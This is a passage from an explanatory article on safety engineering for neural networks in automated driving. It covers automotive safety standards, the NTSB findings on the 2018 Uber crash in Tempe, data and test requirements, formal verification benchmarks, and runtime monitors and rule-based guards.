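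The last idea has a precedent in ISO 26262, which accepts failure rates for hardware that breaks at random. But a chip that wears out fails in one car, while the whole fleet shares a network's errors. Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of them automotive. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared for machine learning. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn and collected the answers in 2017, so the figure is weak evidence about carmakers today. More telling, none of the solutions in the 64 papers they reviewed addressed how to specify requirements.

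### Harm without a fault

A network can work as built and still miss a pedestrian because of low sun. The current edition of ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm caused by this kind of "functional insufficiency", a limit of performance or specification rather than a fault. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could foresee. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists ambiguous sensor readings, uncertain planning and unknown unsafe scenarios as part of the standard's scope.

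The need for a second standard is clearest when the specification is incomplete. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for a bad road surface, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and an analysis under ISO 26262 will produce no requirement about it.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a hazard that even a careful rating would let through, in a Level 2 feature that allows hands-off driving on motorways. The network wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road next to one, so the car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. They rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, which adds up to 6, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 requires further assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability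 above zero. In their example, this leads to a new requirement to confirm the car's location with several kinds of sensor.

ISO 21448 also requires engineers to consider scenarios they have not anticipated. They describe the conditions that trigger known problems, such as low sun, and either improve the system or exclude those conditions from its operational design domain. They search for unknown problems with varied test drives and simulations before release, and with monitoring afterwards. They cannot show that this search is complete, because nobody can list the unknown scenarios.

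### The requirement that was missing in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report records in detail what the car's software computed. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h.

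| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
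| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB links this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because the system's design did not account for jaywalking. The system could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block only from their measured speed, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The design made this worse by discarding an object's earlier positions each time its classification changed, so a person who had been moving steadily across the road became a new object with no history.

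The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within its braking limit. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second. After that second, the system was designed to brake hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

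Other safeguards were also missing. The operator was streaming a television show, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, to avoid interference between the radars and conflicting commands to the brakes. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

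The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, so an analysis restricted to malfunctions would have found nothing. But Uber already knew about the scenario. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and some of them told investigators that they had occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had a procedure for its staff to deal with jaywalkers, but no adequate requirement for the software to do so. The NTSB blamed inadequate management of safety risk, which a better network would not have fixed.

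Uber later changed the software to account for jaywalking and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also phased out the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

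### Requirements on the data

If engineers cannot fully specify what the network should do, they can at least specify what it learns from and what they test it on. Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018 that every safety requirement for a trained component should have two parts, the strongest partial description of its behaviour and a specification of its data. As late as November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that safety standards for cars were behind general AI standards in dealing with data and with the whole life of a system. ISO/PAS 8800, which carries the date 2024, addresses both. (PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.)

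ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains what each standard covers, using the example of a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. The rest of the car, including any ordinary program that prepares the model's input, falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 is needed when a function relies on complex sensors such as cameras, so it applies to a pedestrian detector but not to the battery estimator.

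The life cycle begins when engineers pass safety requirements down from the vehicle to the AI system. They use these to derive requirements for the data, then collect the data, train the model, and test it first by itself and then inside the larger system. After release they monitor the model, and if they modify it, it needs new approval before it goes back into use. If the engineers cannot find suitable data, or the model cannot meet its requirement, they may have to place new requirements on the vehicle, such as restricting the conditions in which it drives or adding a different kind of sensor.

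Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement should have a link to the data requirements that support it, and the other way round. Here is how that might look for detecting a pedestrian within 50 m. The engineers decide that four properties matter:

| Property | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Light | Daylight; dawn or dusk; night with street lamps; night without |
| Distance | Under 20 m; 20 to 35 m; 35 to 50 m |
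| Age | Child; adult; older person |
| Clothing | Light; dark; reflective |

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. The engineers might then write these requirements:

- The test set shall contain at least 300 encounters for each combination, or 32,400 in all. A hundred images of the same person walking past count as one encounter.
- No person and no street shall appear in both the training data and the test data.
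- The cameras that collect the data shall sit where they will sit in the finished car. At the Swedish workshops, participants could not say how far images from a car would serve for a truck, whose camera is higher up.
- The measured distances shall be accurate to 10 cm, because a label that is 1 m out would use up the network's whole tolerance.
- The limit on misses shall apply to each combination separately, so that good results by day cannot hide bad ones at night.

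If the network missed 1% of the people in some combination, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent encounters without a miss. Having no misses in 300 encounters is therefore fairly good evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 encounters per combination.

Ordinary driving will not produce such a data set. Suppose that 5% of the pedestrians a test fleet meets are on unlit roads at night, 30% are between 35 and 50 m away, 5% are children and 40% wear dark clothes. If these properties were independent, 0.03% of the encounters would involve a child in dark clothes, that far away on an unlit road. A data set of 100,000 pedestrians would contain about 30 such children, and probably fewer, since children are mostly indoors at night. The team has to stage the missing encounters, or generate them in a simulator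 and show that the results carry over to real images.

The table covers only the four properties somebody chose, and no amount of data will fix that. Adding four kinds of weather would raise the number of combinations to 432, and adding posture and partly hidden bodies would multiply it again. Herzberg was an adult in a dark coat, at night, on a road with street lamps. The data set could have held thousands of people who matched that description, all on foot at a crosswalk and none pushing a bicycle.

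### From a target for the car to an error rate for the network

A company or regulator normally sets its risk target for the whole car, for instance as a number of injuries per million kilometres. To decide how many misses the data requirements should allow, somebody has to convert this target into an error rate for the pedestrian detector. Werling and colleagues object that the standards do not explain how. For Level 3 and above, they write, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the target down to components but is vague about the method. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken it down.

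A detector's error rate per image is not enough to establish whether it is safe. Suppose that a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of images, and that the car brakes too late only if the detector misses the same person for half a second, which is 15 images in a row at 30 images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.01^15, or one in 10^30, which is negligible. If the cause of the first miss, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, persists for the next 14 images, the chance is close to 1%. To judge the risk, engineers also need to know how errors cluster, how often people step into the road and what the other sensors detect at that moment.

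Werling and colleagues think that Level 2 systems mostly avoid this problem. A simple limit on steering force can prevent sudden swerves that a driver could not correct, and the driver handles milder errors. Engineers can then check a target such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours by driving the car. This depends on drivers paying attention. At Level 3 nobody is supervising, so BMW measured the uncertainty of each part separately and combined them in a simulation of hazardous scenarios.

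Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that engineers set component requirements, estimate the resulting risk for the car, and, if the risk is above the target, tighten the requirements and repeat. This seems workable, but every round depends on the same conversion from component errors to harm on the road, so it does not really answer BMW's objection.

### Driving without a separate pedestrian detector

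All of this assumes that the car has a pedestrian detector, which an end-to-end system may lack. Nvidia's steering network, for instance, has no intermediate output designed to represent a person or a lane, so a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 1 m cannot be applied to it. Engineers can still require the car to behave in certain ways, such as stopping before it reaches a pedestrian. But if the car fails to stop, they cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian, misjudged the distance or wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would wait at the kerb.

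The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded a classification and a predicted path for each object. A network that outputs just steering angles would have left investigators only the sensor recordings and those angles.

Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end driving, mainly because the standard relies on a stable hierarchy of components that people can examine one at a time. Researchers may discover that some part of a trained network responds to pedestrians, but that structure emerged in training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. They also pointed out that end-to-end training can sometimes need exponentially more data than a design whose structure engineers have programmed.

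Nvidia's developers had already given a reason for doing without intermediate steps: people choose outputs such as lane markings partly because they are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. This is a fair argument about performance, but it does not solve the problem of writing requirements. In response to the complaint that the network was opaque, the developers built a tool, which Borg and colleagues describe, that highlights the parts of an image the network used for its steering decision. A highlighted pedestrian gives some reassurance after the event, but it is hard to turn a highlighted region into a requirement with a pass mark.

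Later designs such as UniAD bring the intermediate outputs back. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared network that combines data from several sensors and has separate outputs for labelled regions of the image, three-dimensional boxes around objects, and driving commands. This network is an academic concept without test results.

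When the network outputs boxes, engineers can again require it to locate a pedestrian to within 1 m and measure whether it does. They still need evidence that the driving command uses the box. If the two outputs only branch from shared layers, the network can produce a perfect box around a pedestrian and still output a steering command that doesn't account for that pedestrian.

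## Testing and verifying the trained network

Engineers first test a finished network on held-out data, which are examples with known answers that were not used in training. They usually report a single score, such as the share of pedestrians the network detected. This score is useful for comparing two versions of a network but is a poor measure of safety.

### Breaking down the average score

Suppose a detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in its test set, or 9,900 out of 10,000. The table uses invented figures to break down the 100 misses. A miss counts as dangerous if the person was in the car's path and the car could no longer have stopped in time.

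| Group | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | Dangerous misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults by day | 8,000 | 24 | 0.3% | 2 |
| Adults at night | 1,500 | 45 | 3% | 9 |
| Children by day | 450 | 18 | 4% | 6 |
| Children at night | 50 | 13 | 26% | 8 |

Children at night account for 8 of the 25 dangerous misses, but they make up only 0.5% of the test set, so they hardly affect the average score. If a new version missed 12 fewer adults by day but 5 more children at night, its score would rise to 99.07%, and a team that looked only at the score would prefer it.

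Figures from small groups are also uncertain. Thirteen misses in 50 encounters are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 16% to 40%. Engineers also gradually spoil a test set if they keep using it to choose between versions. If 20 equally good networks each miss 1% of pedestrians in the long run, and their misses are independent, the one with the fewest misses will typically miss about 81 of the 10,000 instead of 100, by luck, and the team will pick it. The remedy is a second test set that nobody uses until the final check.

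Testers often score an end-to-end network by the distance between the path it plans and the path a human driver took in a recording. Guan and colleagues consider this limited evidence of safety. In a recording, the network's mistakes don't affect the images it receives next, because those come from the human driver's car. On the road, a small error puts the car slightly off course, where the view is less like the training data, so the next error may be larger. Testers therefore also run the network in a simulator, where its steering determines the next image.

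### Distribution shift and overconfidence

A held-out test set normally comes from the same roads, cameras and seasons as the training data, so a good score is weak evidence that a network will work elsewhere. Traffic signs illustrate this well because different countries use similar ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three compact networks that researchers in Timișoara, Romania, trained on German signs. The best classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones. Its error rate more than tripled in Belgium and rose fivefold in China, even though the researchers had left out of those tests any type of sign missing from the German data. The networks date from 2023 and suit cheap hardware, so a carmaker's would probably do better in all three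 countries.

A change in light or weather can matter more than crossing a border. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small end-to-end steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a clear simulated highway, a network trained only in clear conditions stayed within 0.28 m of the centre of its lane. It also coped with fog, but it left the lane at night and in low sun. On a second road with tighter bends, a network trained in the same way failed in fog as well. Networks trained on all four conditions stayed in their lanes in all four, so more varied data fixed the problem for the conditions the researchers had thought of. Engineers can measure such a drop in performance once they have data from the new conditions, but Ullrich and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was still unclear how such shifts affect safety.

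A shift would be less dangerous if the network reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong, because the car could then slow down. A classifier computes a score for each class and usually converts the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

confidence in class i = e^(score of i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all classes

The softmax formula converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "clear road" into confidences of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying all three scores by five raises the confidence in "pedestrian" to 99% without changing the ranking. The formula does not prevent an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on the motorway, from producing a large score for one of the classes.

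Engineers can calibrate a network by adjusting its confidence scores so that, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. They do this on the data they have, so both calibration and accuracy can worsen when the inputs in use differ from that data. Engineers need separate methods to detect unfamiliar inputs during use.

### What adversarial inputs imply for accidents

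Someone who wants a network to fail can look for an adversarial input, made by finding the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues' competition included 45 problems of this kind for the traffic-sign networks, pairing each of nine images with five limits on how much each pixel could change, from 1 to 15 brightness steps out of the usual 256. For each problem, a program had to find a change within the limit that altered the answer or prove that none existed. The best program found such a change in 36 cases and left the other nine unresolved.

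Camera noise is far less harmful than an attack that changes the image by the same amount. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. For simplicity, suppose that the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of these numbers and that all the weights have the same size w. If an attacker shifts each number by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 12,288 × εw. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so its typical effect is only √12,288 × εw, or about 111 × εw, which is about 111 times smaller than the effect of the attack.

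The number of adversarial inputs is therefore not an estimate of the crash rate, but it does matter for security. An attacker might alter the camera data or stick a specially designed pattern on a sign, and may not need the network's weights, because some adversarial inputs work on networks of different designs. However, most problems on the road involve no attacker, and training a network to resist tiny malicious alterations to its input does not prepare it for conditions such as fog.

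### Counting active neurons

Since almost any image runs all of a network's code, code coverage is useless for finding gaps in the tests. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron is one of the network's small units of calculation, which adds up weighted inputs and applies the nonlinear step. For a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test ÷ all neurons

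A neuron that no test has activated might contribute to behaviour that nobody has checked, much like a line of code that has never run. The DeepXplore program looked for inputs that activated neurons earlier tests had missed and on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so testers can find likely errors without labelling the images.

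Neuron coverage does at least vary with the network and the tests. The standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100%, and reports continuing to find faulty behaviour after coverage was complete. These results are compatible because the figure depends heavily on the network and the activation threshold, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write "90% neuron coverage" into a requirement.

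The analogy with code is also weak because a neuron, unlike a line of code that only handles wet roads, may contribute to many different answers, and the outcome depends on which neurons are active together. In a network of 300 neurons, two images could achieve full coverage by each activating a different 150, although up to 2^300 patterns of activity are possible.

Researchers responded with finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage correlates only weakly with robustness, or resistance to small input changes, though robustness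 is only one kind of quality. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still rates tests based mainly on accuracy or neural coverage as limited evidence that a whole system is safe. Neuron coverage can help to generate varied tests, but it is a poor measure of whether a network has been tested enough.

### A proof by hand

A test covers one image. Formal verification covers every image in a set that engineers have described mathematically. The usual set contains each image x′ that differs from a given image x by at most ε in every pixel value. If x shows a pedestrian, the robustness property is:

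for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, score of "pedestrian" for x′ > score of any other class for x′

Unlike the grid method, verification programs put the whole set through the network at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with one input and two neurons as their running example, and changing one of its weights gives a version that shows the main difficulty. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

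a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

y = a + b

Say that x is how much brighter or darker an image is than normal, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that y is the resulting steering error in degrees. The engineers want to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

Both x and −x range from −1 to 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the requirement, even though no input violates it. The calculation allowed a and b to be 1 at the same time, which is impossible because a is 1 only for the brightest image and b only for the darkest.

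Now split the problem into two cases:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then a is between 0 and 1 and b is 0, so y is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and b is between 0 and 1, so y is again between 0 and 1.

One of the cases must apply, so this proves that the steering error is never more than 1 degree. But every neuron may need such a split, so a network with n neurons can require 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

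Another way to tighten the bound is to keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and that of ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, and the proof needs no split. The CROWN method uses this idea. In larger networks, the straight lines leave gaps that add up from layer to layer, so the best programs combine lines with splitting.

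### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs that described the positions and movements of two aircraft. Earlier dedicated programs had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations plus ReLU conditions and searches for an input that violates the property being checked. It temporarily allows ReLU conditions to be broken, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. If the search shows that no violating input exists, the property holds.

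The properties that Katz and colleagues proved included real safety requirements, for instance that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Engineers could state this requirement because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed.

Some of the original ACAS Xu calculations took days and others never finished. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, combined splitting with straight-line bounds. Splitting a neuron adds a fact, such as "x is not negative", that straight-line bounds alone cannot fully use. Their method, β-CROWN, builds these facts into the bound through adjustable numbers, which it tunes to make the bound as tight as possible. It runs on graphics processors and was up to a thousand times faster than splitting methods based on linear programming.

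Its successor, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report. Three programs, including the winner, solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The method is also available in commercial engineering software, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows. The table gives the winner's results on some of the competition's problems.

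| Network's task | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
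| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. A problem's difficulty depends on more than the network's size. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest in the table, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, but they use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

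The 94% also includes 1,182 problems that the program solved by finding a violation, and the people who set the photograph problems had removed the easiest ones, so it is not the share of images on which these networks are reliable. A more informative measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program has proved that no change within the limit alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make such proofs possible, on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. With a limit of 2 brightness steps, one network was right on 83.5% of the images and certified on 66.0%. With a limit of 8 steps, a network of the same design was right on 57.2% and certified on 35.5%. This second network misclassified more than two images in five, which is too many for use in any car. *How to Certify Machine Learning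 Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found too little variety in the data and models that researchers studied. Small photographs still dominate these benchmarks.

The verification programs may also be wrong. Eight of the competition's 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a violation with a valid example. α,β-CROWN did so once, and the fourth-placed program did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors, was written largely by an AI coding tool, Claude Code, over two months. On the transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems. No other program's results contradicted these, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known violations, so false proofs would be hard to expose. Rounding is another possible source of error,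 because many methods assume exact arithmetic, which a car's processor does not provide. The organisers eventually want to require each program to output a proof that other software can check.

### Verifying an end-to-end steering network

Ghalan and colleagues tried to prove something closer to safe driving. Their simulated car travelled at a constant 32 km/h, and the network did nothing but steer, using one camera. The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.16 m, mirrors included, which left 0.67 m on each side. A constant steering error θ, in radians, moves a car sideways over time T by approximately:

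sideways movement = v²T²θ ÷ 2L

Here v is the speed, 8.94 m/s, and L is the distance between the axles, 3.0 m. The researchers assumed that an error lasts 1.85 seconds, a value they fitted to test laps on the highway. An error of 0.84 degrees then uses up the whole 0.67 m, so they made that angle the limit.

They also needed a set of images to verify. At regular points along the route, they had the simulator produce a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same position, and blended the two:

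image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The researchers did the same for night and low sun. The verifier then has one unknown, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixel values. They divided the range of s into 16 pieces, used CROWN to calculate an upper bound on how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image, and averaged the result along the route. A network received a certificate if the average deviation could not exceed 0.84 degrees, even if s changed arbitrarily from one point to the next. Each certificate took a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

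They compared the verdicts with simulated laps at full strength:

| Road | Certified, stayed in lane | Refused, left lane | Refused, stayed in lane | Certified, left lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Road with tighter bends | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

No certified network left its lane, which is the most important result. But the test setup partly determined the highway results, because the researchers had used that road to choose the 1.85 seconds. On the other road, the single certified case used the entire 0.67 m margin. The networks were also small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons, and the tests included no traffic.

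A certificate of this kind limits the average steering deviation. It doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, because an error to the left on one bend can cancel an error to the right on another. The researchers had first tried limiting the deviation on the worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well. One of the refused cases suggests that the average can be misleading. For the network trained only in clear conditions, on the road with tighter bends, the average deviation was 69% of the limit in full fog and 101% in fog at 41% strength. Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure hidden between the test cases. Yet the car left its lane in full fog, where their measure was within the limit. The refusal was correct, but the weaker fog can't have caused those departures. Nobody had yet driven the network in the weaker fog.

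### Describing what the proof should cover

More computing power and tighter bounds would raise the solved shares in the competition, but they would not help engineers describe the right set of inputs. A night-time image differs so much from its daytime version that a set of pixel changes large enough to include it also includes countless images that no camera could take. A proof for that whole set would be very hard to obtain, and most proofs that programs do obtain cover much smaller changes. One benchmark in the 2026 competition deals with movements of an indoor robot's camera, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 problems. The movements include shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a camera on a moving car vibrates.

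More realistic descriptions introduce their own errors. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well. But their network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so a proof about one would have been poor evidence about the other. They gave up on rain because a range between two fixed images could not capture its random drops.

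Another approach uses a second network to define which images are checked. One of the competition's benchmarks has a generator that turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier checks, for whole ranges of the five numbers, whether the distance estimated from the image matches the chosen one. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 8 of 21 problems and found violations in 12. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on pictures of cars and vans may be unable to produce an image of an overturned lorry.

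A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for every small change to a particular image. Suppose a manufacturer has proved robustness around 10,000 photographs of ordinary vehicles, and the car then meets a tractor towing a boat, a combination that appeared nowhere in its training data. None of the proofs applies, because the tractor and boat are not within a few brightness steps of any of the photographs. Adding a photograph of them to the set would not be enough, because the network may classify it as "clear road", and the verifier may then prove that it makes the same mistake for every small change to the image.

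Zheng and colleagues recommend focusing proofs on parts of the system whose correctness engineers can specify. A planner that receives a list of objects is a good candidate, because engineers can state exactly a requirement such as "never plan a path through an object on the list". The proof would still depend on the perception network putting the tractor on the list.

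## Monitors, redundancy and human supervision

A car can avoid the tractor and boat even if its perception network labels them "clear road", as long as something else in the car detects an obstacle and can apply the brakes. This backup may be a simple program, a second planner, another sensor or the driver. It makes the product safer than the network alone, but only against errors that the backup does not share and detects in time.

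### Handing over to a simpler controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the standard pattern, known as Simplex. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can verify, with a simple controller that engineers can verify. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain the pattern and extend it. In a car it could work like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed for the next tenth of a second.
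2. A runtime monitor, a separate check that can override the network, predicts where the car would then be and how fast it would be moving.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still stop the car safely from there.
4. If so, the car carries out the proposed action. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the situation looks dangerous. A car at 80 km/h needs about 46 m to stop, including half a second of delay, and it covers 2.2 m in a tenth of a second. The simple controller therefore has to take over about 48 m from a stationary obstacle. At 45 m, braking can no longer prevent a collision, although the car is still two seconds away from the obstacle. If engineers can prove that the simple controller always succeeds when it takes over in time, the proof holds whatever the learned controller does,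 so they don't need to know anything about its weights.

This assumes that the monitor knows how large the gap is. Bansal and colleagues use a conventional lidar algorithm that groups nearby points into obstacles without any learning. Earlier analysis showed that it must detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 60 cm high from 50 m away, but one 30 cm high only from 20 m. With the same brakes and delay as before, the car could safely drive at up to about 83 km/h if it only had to stop for the taller obstacle, and up to about 49 km/h if it had to stop for both. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a certain speed, which depends on the height of the smallest obstacle the car must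 avoid.

A backup like this can also stop the car unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues tested theirs in the CARLA simulator by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so that the learned driver behaved as if it had missed the obstacle. With an obstacle in its lane, the learned driver crashed in all ten runs. The backup prevented every crash, but each run ended when the car stopped, so the car never finished the route. When the obstacle was in the next lane and harmless, the original backup still stopped the car in nine of ten runs.

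The improved version uses the network's lane detection to work out which lane the obstacle is in, and with it the car finished seven of the ten runs. In a different simulator, the backup passed the obstacle's position to the planner, which could then change course before emergency braking began, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. All these tests used stationary obstacles and assumed working sensors, so the guarantee does not extend to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

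Bansal and colleagues let a verified backup rely on some outputs of an unverified network. They defend this apparently self-defeating choice by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, and they only allow the backup to use outputs that neither feed into the network's obstacle detection nor depend on it. But in their test car, one end-to-end network computed both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so low sun could cause errors in both at once. By their calculation, the improved version is then at least as risky as the original backup, though no riskier than having no backup.

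### Rules that limit the learned command

A less drastic backup leaves the neural network driving and corrects individual commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule calculates a limit on the throttle and brake or on the steering. If the network's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all five rules.

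The red-light rule, for instance, uses the highest speed from which the car can stop within the remaining distance d at a deceleration a:

v = √(2ad)

With 20 m left and braking of 4 m/s², the car can stop from a speed of at most 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. If the car is going faster, the guard makes it brake.

Kurd and Kelly suggested in 2003 that a fixed limit might be enough to block a network's hazardous outputs. In driving, the limits change with the scene, so the guard that enforces them needs the positions of obstacles. It gets most of this information from the driving network itself, and uses radar to detect solid objects that the network may not recognise.

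Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on 100 pairs of simulated routes. Each pair had the same rare hazard on both routes, with familiar objects on one and unfamiliar objects on the other.

| Share of routes | Network alone | With the guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar: completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar: hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Unfamiliar: hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
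| Unfamiliar: hit a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Unfamiliar: penalised for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Familiar: completed successfully | 93.3% | 92.3% |

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects, and its main drawback was delay. The car hit a pedestrian on 3% of routes, which would be unacceptable in ordinary traffic, but the benchmark's designers chose the hazards on these routes for being rare and difficult. The guard also can't find a better path. When the network planned a route into the oncoming lane, no permitted command would have made progress, so the guard kept the car stopped until time ran out.

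### Storing every known error

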